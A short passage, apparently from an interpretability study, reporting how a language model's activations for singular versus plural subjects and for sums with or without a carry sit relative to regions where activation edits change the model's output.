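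The positions of the activations were more informative. In the test of real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where edits produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the addition task, activations for sums with and without a carry were clearly separated, but both lay in the region where edits left the answer unchanged. The direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by ten.
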